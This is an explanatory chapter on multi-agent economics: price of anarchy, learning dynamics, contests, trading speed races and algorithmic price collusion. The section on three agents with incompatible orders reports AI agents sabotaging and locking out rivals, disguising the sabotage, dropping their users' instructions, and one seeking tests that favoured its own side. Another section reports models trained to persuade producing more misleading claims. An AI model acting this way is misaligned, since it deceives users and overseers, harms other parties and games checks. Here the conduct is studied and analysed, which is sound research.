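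*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) gives a short argument that this loss is limited. Suppose each bidder in turn switches to bidding half its value. The bidder with the highest value, *v*, either wins and makes a profit of *v*/2, or loses because someone else bid at least *v*/2. In both cases, its profit after switching plus the original winning bid is at least *v*/2. The other bidders can't lose money by switching. At equilibrium, no bidder can raise its average profit by switching, so the bidders' actual total profit plus the winning bid must average at least half the highest value. That sum is the welfare, so average welfare at equilibrium is at least half of the best possible. Replacing the half-value bid with a carefully chosen random bid raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%.

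The 63% guarantee holds even when the bidders' values are correlated. Jin and Lu proved that when the values are independent, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/*e*², about 86.5%, and that no higher guarantee is possible.

### Competitive floors

In the case where welfare falls to 86.5%, one strong bidder faces many weak ones. Trivedi and colleagues expect markets for AI answers to look different, because developers often train cheaper models to imitate the best ones, which gives the best models close substitutes. They describe this closeness with a competitive floor. A market has a floor at a fraction α if, with probability at least 1 − ε, at least *m* bidders value the prompt at no less than α times the average highest value.

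In the simplest case, two bidders always clear the floor. Competition between them keeps the winning bid, and therefore welfare, at or above α of the optimum. The auction also preserves at least 1 − 1/*e* of whatever the optimum offers above the floor. The guaranteed share is then

α + (1 − 1/*e*)(1 − α) = (1 − 1/*e*) + α/*e*.

With α = 0.5, the guarantee is about 82%. It weakens quickly if the competition is unreliable. Suppose the floor is at 90% of the average highest value but holds for only 90% of prompts. If only two bidders clear the floor, the guarantee falls back to about 63%. With four bidders it is 74%, and with sixteen it is 84%.

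Trivedi and colleagues then simulated such auctions with 110 language models as bidders, using EmbedLLM, a dataset of 112 models' scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts. A model's value was its estimated chance of answering correctly minus a cost that rose with its size. Each bidder was told its own value and the general type of prompt, but only the distribution of its rivals' values. At a typical equilibrium, the auction achieved 99.2% of the best possible welfare. The researchers also looked for a bad equilibrium by having each bidder choose the bid that hurt welfare most while giving up at most 5% of its best available profit. Welfare was still 98.8% of the best possible, although the competitive floor guaranteed only 79.9%.

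The choice of winner did matter, since assigning prompts at random achieved only 54.2%. Sending each type of prompt to the model with the best average for that type achieved 89.4%. The auction did better because a specialist could outbid the model with the best average on prompts that suited the specialist.

Losses were larger where there was less competition. In a market with one strong general model and three weaker, narrower ones, the bad equilibrium lost 5.1% of welfare. A similar market with two general models and two weak ones lost 0.8%. The welfare floor allowed losses of 29.9% and 27.9%, so it greatly overstated the loss in both cases.

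These results describe bidders close to equilibrium, and Trivedi and colleagues warn that agents still learning to bid could do considerably worse, or better. The results also depend on the assumption that users pay exactly what an answer is worth to them, so the 99.2% doesn't show whether users get a good deal.

### Bad equilibria that learners leave

The price of anarchy can also overstate the loss when learning agents would abandon the worst equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues show this for the six-server example that makes the 5/2 limit exact. An agent that switches alone from the bad equilibrium to the short way neither gains nor loses. But once agent 1 has switched, agent 2 can cut its cost from 5 to 3 by doing the same, or agent 3 can cut its cost from 6 to 4. The short way is strictly better for an agent whenever there is any chance that one of the others will take it, so agents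 that experiment even slightly will drift to the good equilibrium.

Agents must be exactly tied between staying and leaving for an example to reach the highest ratio the theorem allows. Piliouras and colleagues proved that this tie makes the standard worst cases for linear delays unstable, and that under a broad class of gradual learning rules almost no starting point leads to them. Agents may still take time to leave, however. In a four-agent example, simulated learners that came near the bad equilibrium became very slow before moving away.

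Many bad equilibria are stable, though. In the job-queue game, for example, learning only makes the agents more certain to flood.

### Learners that overshoot

Agents can also do much worse than any equilibrium if they react too strongly to what they observe. Suppose many agents choose between two identical servers, and the delay on each server equals the share of agents using it. The only equilibrium is an even split, where everyone waits 0.5. This is also the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1.

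Suppose the agents learn with the weights method described earlier. After each round they multiply the ratio of the first server's share to the second's by *e*^(−*ad*), where *d* is the first server's delay minus the second's, and *a* is the step size, which sets how strongly they react. If 60% start on the first server and *a* is 2, the share falls to 50.1% after one round. If *a* is 10, it falls to 17%, then alternates between about 99% and 1%. The agents are right to shift toward the faster server, but they all shift at once and overcrowd it. The average wait is then about 0.99, almost twice the optimum.

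Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, proved that this happens with any fixed reaction to delay, however weak, once there are enough agents. If the two routes differ, so that the equilibrium split is uneven, large populations can become chaotic instead of alternating regularly. Chaos here means that there are infinitely many starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then move apart.

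The guarantee for agents that learn without regret doesn't apply here, because the alternating agents have a regret of nearly half a unit per round. An agent that had stayed on one server throughout would have waited 0.5 on average. An operator who looks only at average loads could miss the problem, because each server's share still averages exactly 50%.

Piliouras and colleagues extended the result to delays that rise as a power *p* of the share, so a server with a higher *p* clogs more suddenly. The even split becomes unstable when *a* exceeds 2^(*p*+1)/*p*, which is 4 for *p* = 1. Just above that threshold, the agents alternate between splits that are close to even, and the average delay stays near the optimum. As *a* grows, almost all of them crowd onto one server at a time and wait about 1, compared with (1/2)^*p* under an even split, so the average delay approaches 2^*p* times the optimum.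 The limit on the price of anarchy grows only about as fast as *p*/ln *p*. For *p* = 10, no equilibrium in any network with such delays has an average delay more than about 3.5 times the optimum, but overreacting agents can approach 1,024 times. Piliouras and colleagues call this behaviour chaotic, although in the symmetric game it is a regular two-step cycle.

The classical reply is that agents should take smaller steps. With two identical servers and *p* = 1, any step size below 4 leads them to the even split. *Routing in an Uncertain World* (Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, 2022) notes that, with a well-chosen step size, the same learning method reaches equilibrium in general road networks, on average over time.

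But a safe step depends on the whole system. The number *a* combines an agent's reaction to each unit of delay with the number of agents raised to the power *p*. If *p* is 4 and the number of agents doubles, each agent must react one-sixteenth as strongly to keep *a* the same. Piliouras and colleagues argue that independent agents can't be expected to know how many others there are or how sharply delays rise. Vu and colleagues designed a method that doesn't need this knowledge, but it is meant for a single service, such as a navigation app, that routes all the traffic.

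Letting agents adjust their own step sizes does not necessarily prevent chaos. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates*, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023) studied agents that take large steps when two routes have performed about equally and smaller steps when one has been clearly better. Large populations still became chaotic because the steps never shrank to zero.

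Step sizes that shrink to zero eventually solve the problem for a fixed population, but perhaps not soon enough. If *a* starts at 100 times the threshold and falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, it takes 10,000 rounds to reach the threshold. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) points out that an agent whose step size approaches zero also stops learning from new observations. That is a serious drawback if demand keeps changing. Chotibut and colleagues add that if the population keeps growing, even slowly, the steps may never shrink enough to offset the growth.

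The reply is therefore convincing where one operator controls how fast all the agents react, but much weaker where many principals run their own agents and nobody sets a common pace. However, the models behind these results assume that all agents update at the same time, and agents that took turns would probably overshoot less.

### Adding a constant to every cost

The ratio also depends on where the measurement of cost begins. In Pigou's example, a thousand drivers spend 1,000 minutes in total at equilibrium and 750 at best. Suppose every driver must first spend 9 minutes on a shared road that never slows down. This adds 9 minutes to both options, so drivers make the same choices, but the ratio changes. The ratio also changes, with the same traffic, if the operator counts only the time beyond the first half-minute of each trip.

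| Time counted for each trip | Total at equilibrium | Lowest total | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two roads only | 1,000 min | 750 min | 1.33 | 250 min |
| With 9 minutes added | 10,000 min | 9,750 min | 1.03 | 250 min |
| With half a minute subtracted | 500 min | 250 min | 2.00 | 250 min |

Piliouras and colleagues argue that this undermines the limits themselves. The 5/2 limit applies to delays of the form *ax* + *b*, where neither *a* nor *b* is negative. A machine might take 1 second when it has one job and 2 seconds more for each further job, because it needs a second to reset between jobs. Its delay is 2*x* − 1, which is positive whenever the machine has at least one job, but the 5/2 limit doesn't apply because *b* is −1.

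Once such delays are allowed, no finite limit exists. In one of their games, two agents each choose A or B. If the first picks B and the second picks A, each has a cost of 1. If they do the reverse, each has a cost of *w*, which can be any number above 1. If they match, each has a cost of *w* + 1. The reverse choice is an equilibrium because an agent that switches alone raises its own cost by 1. The total cost at this equilibrium is *w* times the optimum. Here, unlike in the six-server example, agents that start close enough to the bad equilibrium stay there.

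An operator who quotes a price of anarchy should therefore say what the costs include and also give the loss in minutes or dollars. The ratio can then guarantee that a design is safe enough whichever equilibrium the agents reach or, where a smoothness proof applies, as long as their regret stays low. Forecasting the actual loss requires other evidence, such as simulations with the agents' own learning rules and a realistic number of participants.

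## When do AI agents escalate against each other?

Escalation can be individually rational when an agent's reward depends on being ahead of its rivals. The economist Gordon Tullock's contest model extends the earlier example, in which two agents bid for a contract, to any number of agents. Real conflicts can also be compared with the model's equilibrium, and spending above it suggests that the agents have misjudged something.

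### The contest model

Chowdhury and Marini (2023), in *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments*, set out the basic version. There are *n* agents competing for a prize worth *V*. Agent *i* spends *x*ᵢ, which it can't recover, and wins with a probability equal to its share of the total spending. If the other agents spend *Y* between them, agent *i* gains on average

*V* · *x*ᵢ/(*x*ᵢ + *Y*) − *x*ᵢ.

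Spending slightly more raises the first term at a rate of *V* · *Y*/(*x*ᵢ + *Y*)² and costs 1 per unit. The agent does best where the two are equal:

*V* · *Y*/(*x*ᵢ + *Y*)² = 1.

At equilibrium all the agents spend the same amount *x*, so *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. The condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1, which gives

*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

The agents together spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*. Each wins with probability 1/*n*, the same as if nobody had spent anything and the prize had been awarded at random. The table shows the result for a prize of 100.

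| Agents | Each spends | Total spent | Each gains on average | Each would gain if nobody spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1 |

Two agents waste half the prize, and a hundred waste 99% of it. Together, *n* agents keep *V*/*n* out of a possible *V*, so the price of anarchy is 1/*n*, which approaches zero as the number of agents grows. There is only one equilibrium, so the price of stability is also 1/*n*.

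This calculation counts only gains and losses to the agents' principals and treats all spending as waste. If rivals compete by improving their products, customers may gain some of what the principals lose. If they compete by misleading customers, the full loss is larger than the table shows.

The waste also depends on how quickly the cost of effort rises. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) finds that agents waste a share (1/γ) · (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize when cost is proportional to effort raised to the power γ. With γ = 2, each further unit of effort costs more than the last, and even a very large field of agents wastes only about half the prize. An agent that can rent more computing time at a constant hourly price is closer to γ = 1, the case in the table.

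People in Tullock contests usually spend more than the equilibrium amount. Chowdhury and Marini reanalysed average spending from 30 laboratory studies in the United States and Europe, and found that the excess grows by about 20% of the equilibrium amount with each additional contestant. At equilibrium, four contestants together spend 75% of the prize's value, so if they overspend by a third, they spend all of it. The excess was larger in single-round contests, which Chowdhury and Marini attribute to inexperience. It is unclear whether language models overspend in the same way. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) found no published study comparing them with people in these contests.

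### The speed race in financial markets

The best measurements of an automated arms race come from high-frequency trading, where programs compete to react to news first. These programs are far more specialised than language-model agents, but their owners have an incentive to outdo each other.

On a stock exchange, some firms post standing offers to buy or sell. When public news changes a stock's value, these offers are briefly out of date. The program that posted an offer tries to cancel it, while rival programs try to trade on it first, which is called sniping. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, traced the problem to most exchanges processing messages continuously, one at a time. If *N* equally fast firms react to the same news, one tries to cancel and the other *N* − 1 try to snipe. The firm that posted the offer is therefore sniped with probability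 (*N* − 1)/*N*, even though it saw the news as soon as anyone else.

A tiny lead can be worth a great deal. Budish (2023) recalls in *Viewpoint* that in 2010 Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable that cut the round trip for data between New York and Chicago from 16 milliseconds to 13, and that the cable was soon obsolete. Budish and colleagues also tracked price gaps between a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 share index. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the median gap fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but exploiting the gaps stayed just as profitable. Faster programs changed who earned those profits.

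In the model, firms keep joining the speed race until profits from it just cover the cost of being fast. Total spending on speed then equals the prize, as in a Tullock contest with very many agents. Investors ultimately pay for this spending, because firms that post offers widen the gap between their buying and selling prices to cover their losses from sniping.

The races were difficult to measure because ordinary market data record only successful orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. They counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same stock at the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together, usually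 within about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), for the second participant to have been reacting to the first.

The average stock in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races took up 0.043 seconds of a stock's trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume. The average race was worth about £2, but profits across the market were about £42 for every £1 million traded, or some £60 million a year in Britain.

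Aquilina and colleagues extended the estimate to stock markets worldwide and got about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how close together messages must be to count as a race. They calculated that eliminating the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The worldwide figure rests on data from one exchange in 2015 and leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It also estimates only what firms win from the races. The model predicts that firms spend an equal amount on speed, but the researchers did not measure that spending.

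The results suggest that staying in this race is individually rational. The six most active firms won 82% of the races. Slower firms posted 58% of the offers that others sniped but did only about 20% of the sniping. A firm that stopped investing in speed would win fewer races and lose more money on its own outdated offers, while the others kept racing.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

It is harder to tell whether escalation was rational in an experiment that Anthropic based on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. Three copies of one model were told to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine, the program ran on a fourth, and a run lasted four hours. Agents of every model tested resorted to sabotage, and sometimes disguised what they had done.

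Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and sorted them by how the conflict ended. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one refused to go on, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, so at most two or three ended any other way. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, force was common and dozens of episodes were still unresolved when time ran out.

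Much of the evidence suggests that agents escalate because they misread each other. Each agent took the others for saboteurs when they were only following their own users' orders. Agents that worked this out often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in, even though their orders had not changed. The differences between models also support this explanation, since all of them faced the same conflict and some nearly always found a way out.

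But the conflict was real, because the program could end up in only one language. If a user cared only about getting their preferred language, locking out the other agents might have been their agent's best response, however well it understood them. Force also did not always come from a lack of skill. In some episodes, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents locked out their rivals before reversing this and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks do not necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner.

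A truce could also leave a user without the result they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up their users' instructions. One agent looked for tests that would appear neutral but favour its own language. In the contest model, three agents that fight over a prize gain *V*/9 each on average, while a fair draw would give them *V*/3 each. All three users would therefore benefit from agreeing to a fair tournament in advance. But once the result is known, a loser that cares only about its own language would do better to start fighting again, so the agreement needs some way to bind the losers.

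Anthropic did not assign payoffs to the outcomes, so nobody can calculate the best response. Most likely, incompatible orders started the conflict and misreading made it hostile. Agents may manage less well in practice than the truces suggest, because copies of one model probably agree more easily than agents from different developers do.

### Choices in arms-race dilemmas

Rational escalation is easier to distinguish from error when the payoffs are known. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 scenarios, each of which specifies how both sides rank the outcomes. GPT-5.1 wrote the scenarios by fitting entries from a catalogue of AI risks to six standard two-player games.

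In one scenario, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which speeding up counts as defecting. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up and Claude Opus 4.5 chose limits.

On average, the models chose the best option for the two sides together in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and in 77% of the scenarios based on Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither does. An earlier version of the benchmark, with 2,009 scenarios, gave similar figures of 44% and about 80%.

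The higher score in Chicken doesn't necessarily show greater concern for the other side. An agent that expects its rival to stand firm serves its own principal best by backing down. The scoring is also more lenient, because the total payoff is often the same whether one side gives way or both do, and then either outcome counts as correct.

Scores in prisoner's dilemmas varied widely around the average. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98%, GPT-5.2 59%, DeepSeek V3.2 8% and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Speeding up is the individually rational choice in a single round, so a low score does not indicate poor reasoning. Restraint is riskier for the principal. If one minister took advice from Opus and the other from Grok, the first would usually accept limits while the second raced ahead, which is the first minister's worst outcome. This gives principals a reason to choose the more aggressive adviser.

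These were one-off decisions in written stories, whereas real states can inspect each other's weapons and retaliate later. But repeated interaction doesn't guarantee restraint. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards.

### Competing for an audience

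Agents that compete for customers or voters can escalate by becoming more persuasive, and some of the resulting harm may fall on the audience. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Another language model, playing 20 different characters, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, also on the audience's reasons for its choices. A separate model checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

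The table shows the results for the version that included the audience's reasons. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Model and task | Gain | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
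| Llama, elections | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For Llama's sales pitches, the difference was about three in every thousand.

It is less certain that the false claims won over the audience. El and Zou found a strong positive correlation between success and harmful content in most of their comparisons. But Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while winning almost no extra customers, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Some of the decline in truthfulness may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than a tactic that competition rewards.

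Even so, sellers have a reason to train their models this way. When El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, the people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. A seller whose rival uses such a model will lose customers unless it uses one too. If both use the same trained model, they should split the customers evenly again, but the customers will read more false claims.

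## How do independent reinforcement learners arrive at high prices?

Customers suffer when sellers' agents compete too little on price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error, set prices in a simulated market. The learners could not communicate and knew nothing about the market beforehand, and each tried to maximise only its own profit. Almost all of them settled on prices above the competitive price. Many later studies use the same market, so their results are fairly easy to compare.

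### The standard pricing market

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. In every period both set a price at the same moment, and each potential buyer then picks one of the products or buys nothing. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of potential buyers who choose the first seller is

*q*₁ = *e*^((*a* − *p*₁)/μ) ÷ [*e*^((*a* − *p*₁)/μ) + *e*^((*a* − *p*₂)/μ) + 1].

Economists call this logit demand. The parameter *a* = 2 measures the quality of the products, and μ = 0.25 measures how much buyers' tastes differ. The smaller μ is, the more buyers switch when one seller is slightly cheaper. The final 1 represents the option of buying nothing. With a unit cost of *c* = 1, the first seller's profit is (*p*₁ − 1) · *q*₁.

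The competitive price is 1.473. If both sellers charge it, *e*^(0.527/0.25) is about 8.23, so each sells to 8.23/17.46, or 47%, of potential buyers and earns 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. Neither can earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The sellers' joint profit is highest at the monopoly price of 1.925, where each sells to 36% of potential buyers and earns 0.337. In the experiment, sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between about 1.43 and 1.97.

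An index shows where a price *p* lies between the two benchmarks:

price index = (*p* − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473).

The price index is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues use the same formula with profits in place of prices. The two versions give different numbers because profit barely changes near the monopoly price. If both sellers charge 1.775, the price index is 0.67 but the profit index is 0.87.

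### How Q-learning sets a price

The learners use Q-learning, which stores what it learns in a table. The state is the pair of prices that the sellers charged in the last period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. For each state *s*, the table has an entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each of the 15 prices *a* that the seller could charge next, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the seller's total future profit if it charges *a* now and the prices with the highest estimates afterwards. In this total, each period's profit counts δ = 0.95 times as much as profit one period earlier.

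After each period, the program updates the one entry it has just used:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) · old *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α · [π + δ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)].

Here π is the profit it has just earned, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is the highest entry for that state. The learning rate α is 0.15, so the old estimate keeps 85% of the weight.

Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 in the last period. If they did so for ever, each would earn 0.323 a period, worth 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46 in total. Let the first seller's entry for charging 1.78 again be 6.46, and its entry for undercutting to 1.62 be 6.50. It therefore undercuts, and earns 0.355 while its rival stays at 1.78. Suppose the highest entry for the new state is only 6.10, because in the past the rival has tended to cut its price at this point. The entry for undercutting becomes

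0.85 × 6.50 + 0.15 × (0.355 + 0.95 × 6.10) ≈ 6.45.

This is below 6.46, so the next time both prices are 1.78, the seller will keep its price at 1.78. Undercutting raised the seller's profit by 10% that period, but the estimated value of undercutting fell because of the state that followed.

A seller that always chose the highest entry would never test most of its options. In period *t*, each learner therefore picks a random price with probability *e*^(−β*t*). In the main experiment β was 4 millionths, so this probability was 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. Under certain conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best strategy in a stable environment. This guarantee does not hold here because each learner's rival is also learning.

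### The original result and its replication

Calvano and colleagues ran each pair until neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Nearly all pairs met this condition, and in 1,000 runs of the main experiment they averaged 85% on the profit index. The average stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the learning rate and how quickly exploration faded.

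The two sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28% of runs. In another 37%, each charged a constant price but the two prices differed, and in the rest their prices cycled. In about half the runs, each seller's strategy was a best response to the other's, at least in the states they actually visited.

High prices depended on the learners valuing future profits. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, the profit index fell to 16%. This is close to the competitive outcome, because the competitive price was not among the 15 options and charging the next price above it would already give an index of about 12%. Learners with no memory of past prices also came close to the competitive outcome.

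The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for one period, after which both went back to their learned strategies. The rival lowered its own price in the next period, and the two usually returned to their earlier prices after five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, however large the forced cut was. The seller that made the cut lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average and gained in fewer than 5% of cases. Calvano and colleagues interpret the rival's response as a punishment, but later researchers dispute this interpretation.

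Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs, each trained for 2 million periods. The average price index was 0.668 (standard deviation 0.184), which corresponds to a price of 1.775. That price gives a profit index of about 0.87, close to the original 85%. The sellers also responded to a forced price cut as they had in the original experiment. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 pairs the sellers returned to their earlier prices or price cycle.

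### How much buyers lose

Consumer surplus is the value buyers get from their purchases minus the price they pay. With logit demand and both sellers charging *p*, it averages μ · ln(2*e*^((*a* − *p*)/μ) + 1) per potential buyer. Adding the sellers' profits gives total surplus, which is highest when the price equals the cost.

| Price | Share who buy | Consumer surplus | Profit of both sellers | Total surplus |
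|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cost) | 99% | 1.176 | 0 | 1.176 |
| 1.473 (competitive) | 94% | 0.715 | 0.446 | 1.161 |
| 1.775 (learned) | 83% | 0.445 | 0.644 | 1.089 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 73% | 0.327 | 0.675 | 1.002 |

At the learned price, total surplus is 1.089, about 93% of the maximum of 1.176. That ratio understates the harm to buyers, whose surplus falls from 0.715 at the competitive price to 0.445, a loss of 38%. Of the 0.270 that buyers lose, 0.198 goes to the sellers and 0.072 disappears because some people no longer buy.

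If only the sellers count, the ranking reverses. They earn 66% of the highest possible joint profit at the competitive price and 95% at the learned price. For the sellers, the learners have almost solved the prisoner's dilemma that makes sellers undercut each other.

The calculation assumes that both sellers always charge 1.775. That price is an average over many pairs of sellers, some of which charged unequal or changing prices, so the figures are approximate.

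### Why some algorithms end up competing

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, tried two other learning methods in the same kind of market. One was the weights method described earlier. The other, called follow the perturbed leader, picks the action with the best past record after adding random noise to the records. Both reached the competitive price.

These methods judge a price by what it would have earned against the prices the rival charged. In the market above, no seller charges more than 1.97. The best reply to 1.97 is about 1.68, so any price above 1.68 earns less than 1.68 would, whatever the rival charges. Both learners eventually drop those prices. The best reply to 1.68 is about 1.56, so they next drop prices above 1.56, then those above 1.51, and so on down towards 1.473. The same process rules out prices that are too low.

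Q-learning can escape this process because its estimates include the value of the next state. As Nisan and Zerah explain, a Q-learner can learn that a price cut leads to a state in which both sellers earn little, and so pass up the immediate gain. Good long-term planning is usually considered a strength in an agent, but here it means customers pay higher prices.

Learners that don't plan ahead can also end up with high prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven conventional learning algorithms in a harsher market where the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Two sellers using an algorithm called UCB stayed near the highest price allowed. UCB tries whichever price might still turn out to be the most profitable, given how little it knows about each one. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 had reached competitive prices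 after 10 million periods.

A likely reason is that sellers who try the same prices at the same time rarely see what happens when only one of them is cheaper, so they don't learn that undercutting is profitable. Hansen, Misra and Pai found that two sellers using upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms tend to do this when sales are not too noisy, according to the literature review in Klein's *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2020).

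Something similar may help Q-learners to reach high prices. When one seller tries a high price, its rival gains customers and earns more at whatever price it is charging. If the same two sellers keep meeting, these shared good periods can raise both their estimates together, even if neither is reacting to the other. Economists call this spontaneous coupling.

Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, tested whether repeated meetings between the same sellers raise prices. In a version of the standard market, Q-learners either kept one rival throughout or changed rivals at random about every 50 periods. Keeping the same rival raised the profit index, averaged over training, by 0.27, and the index was higher in all 20 paired comparisons. Prices rose even when sellers couldn't see their rivals' prices. These results fit the coupling account but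 don't establish it, since only about half of the more detailed predictions the researchers derived from it were in the right direction.

Many firms use simpler software than any of these learners. According to *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), this software typically estimates demand from the firm's own past prices and sales, often ignoring competitors, and then sets the price that looks most profitable. This can also produce high prices. If two sellers happen to raise their prices together, each loses few customers, and software that ignores the rival will underestimate how sensitive customers are to price.

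In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) found that when sellers ignore rivals' prices, persistent experimentation makes prices competitive. With too little experimentation, prices can settle anywhere from near the competitive level to near the collusive one, depending on chance. Sellers that take rivals' prices into account earn more than those that don't, so each firm has a reason to switch to software that does. If they all switch, prices become competitive, which means individually rational choices protect buyers in this case.

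### More sellers, more prices and taking turns

Adding sellers lowers the prices that Q-learners charge, but not to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues found that the average profit index fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Part of the fall occurred because each learner's table grows with the number of sellers, so each entry is updated less often. When three sellers had more time to explore, the index rose to about 75%.

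Other changes to the market weakened the result without removing it. The index was still 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's, and 70% when demand varied strongly at random. It fell below 60% when a seller entered and left the market at random.

Giving sellers more prices to choose from has a larger but less certain effect. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso fixed training at 2 million periods and found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. The latter corresponds to a profit index of about 37%, whereas Calvano and colleagues found 70% with 100 prices. The difference may come from the length of training, because Calvano and colleagues trained each pair until its behaviour was stable.

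Real sellers also rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein had two Q-learners take turns, each responding only to the other's current price. They sold identical products, and the cheaper seller got all the buyers. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in an equilibrium with profits above the competitive level, and 241 of those reached the highest possible joint profit.

With 25 possible prices, almost no run ended in an equilibrium. Instead, the sellers undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle began again. The same seller always made the jump, while the other earned more by waiting. Average profits still exceeded the competitive benchmark, so buyers overpaid.

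### How long the learning takes

The original experiment's main weakness as a guide to real markets is how slowly its learners settled. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 periods on average, which would be 97 years if sellers changed prices every hour. Profits began to rise long before then, but only gradually.

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel argue that such a timescale is irrelevant to a firm's aims. They also point out that both sellers must use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment, even though other pricing rules perform better. In their view, so much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit agreement.

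Firms could shorten the process by first training their software in a simulation. To test how much of this training would carry over, Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with rivals that had trained elsewhere. The profit index immediately fell from 85% to about 20%. It rose again as the sellers adapted to each other, and settled somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original time. Training in advance therefore saves time, but sellers still have to learn to coordinate with each new rival.

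Newer algorithms learn faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used soft actor-critic, which replaces the table with neural networks. Each experience changes the estimates for many similar prices at once, so the sellers need far fewer periods. They can reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, which is still nearly six years if prices change hourly. These prices appear to be mutual best responses, judging by tests with a one-period price cut.

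The faster learners were also less successful at keeping prices high. Their profit index averaged about 30% with two sellers and 25% with three. Random pricing would score about 40%, so the average alone is weak evidence of learned cooperation. In 36% of Frick's tests, however, a seller that briefly undercut its rival gained nothing. If both sellers charged the same price, a profit index of 30% would mean a price of about 1.56, and consumers would lose about 11% of their surplus, compared with 38% with the Q-learners.

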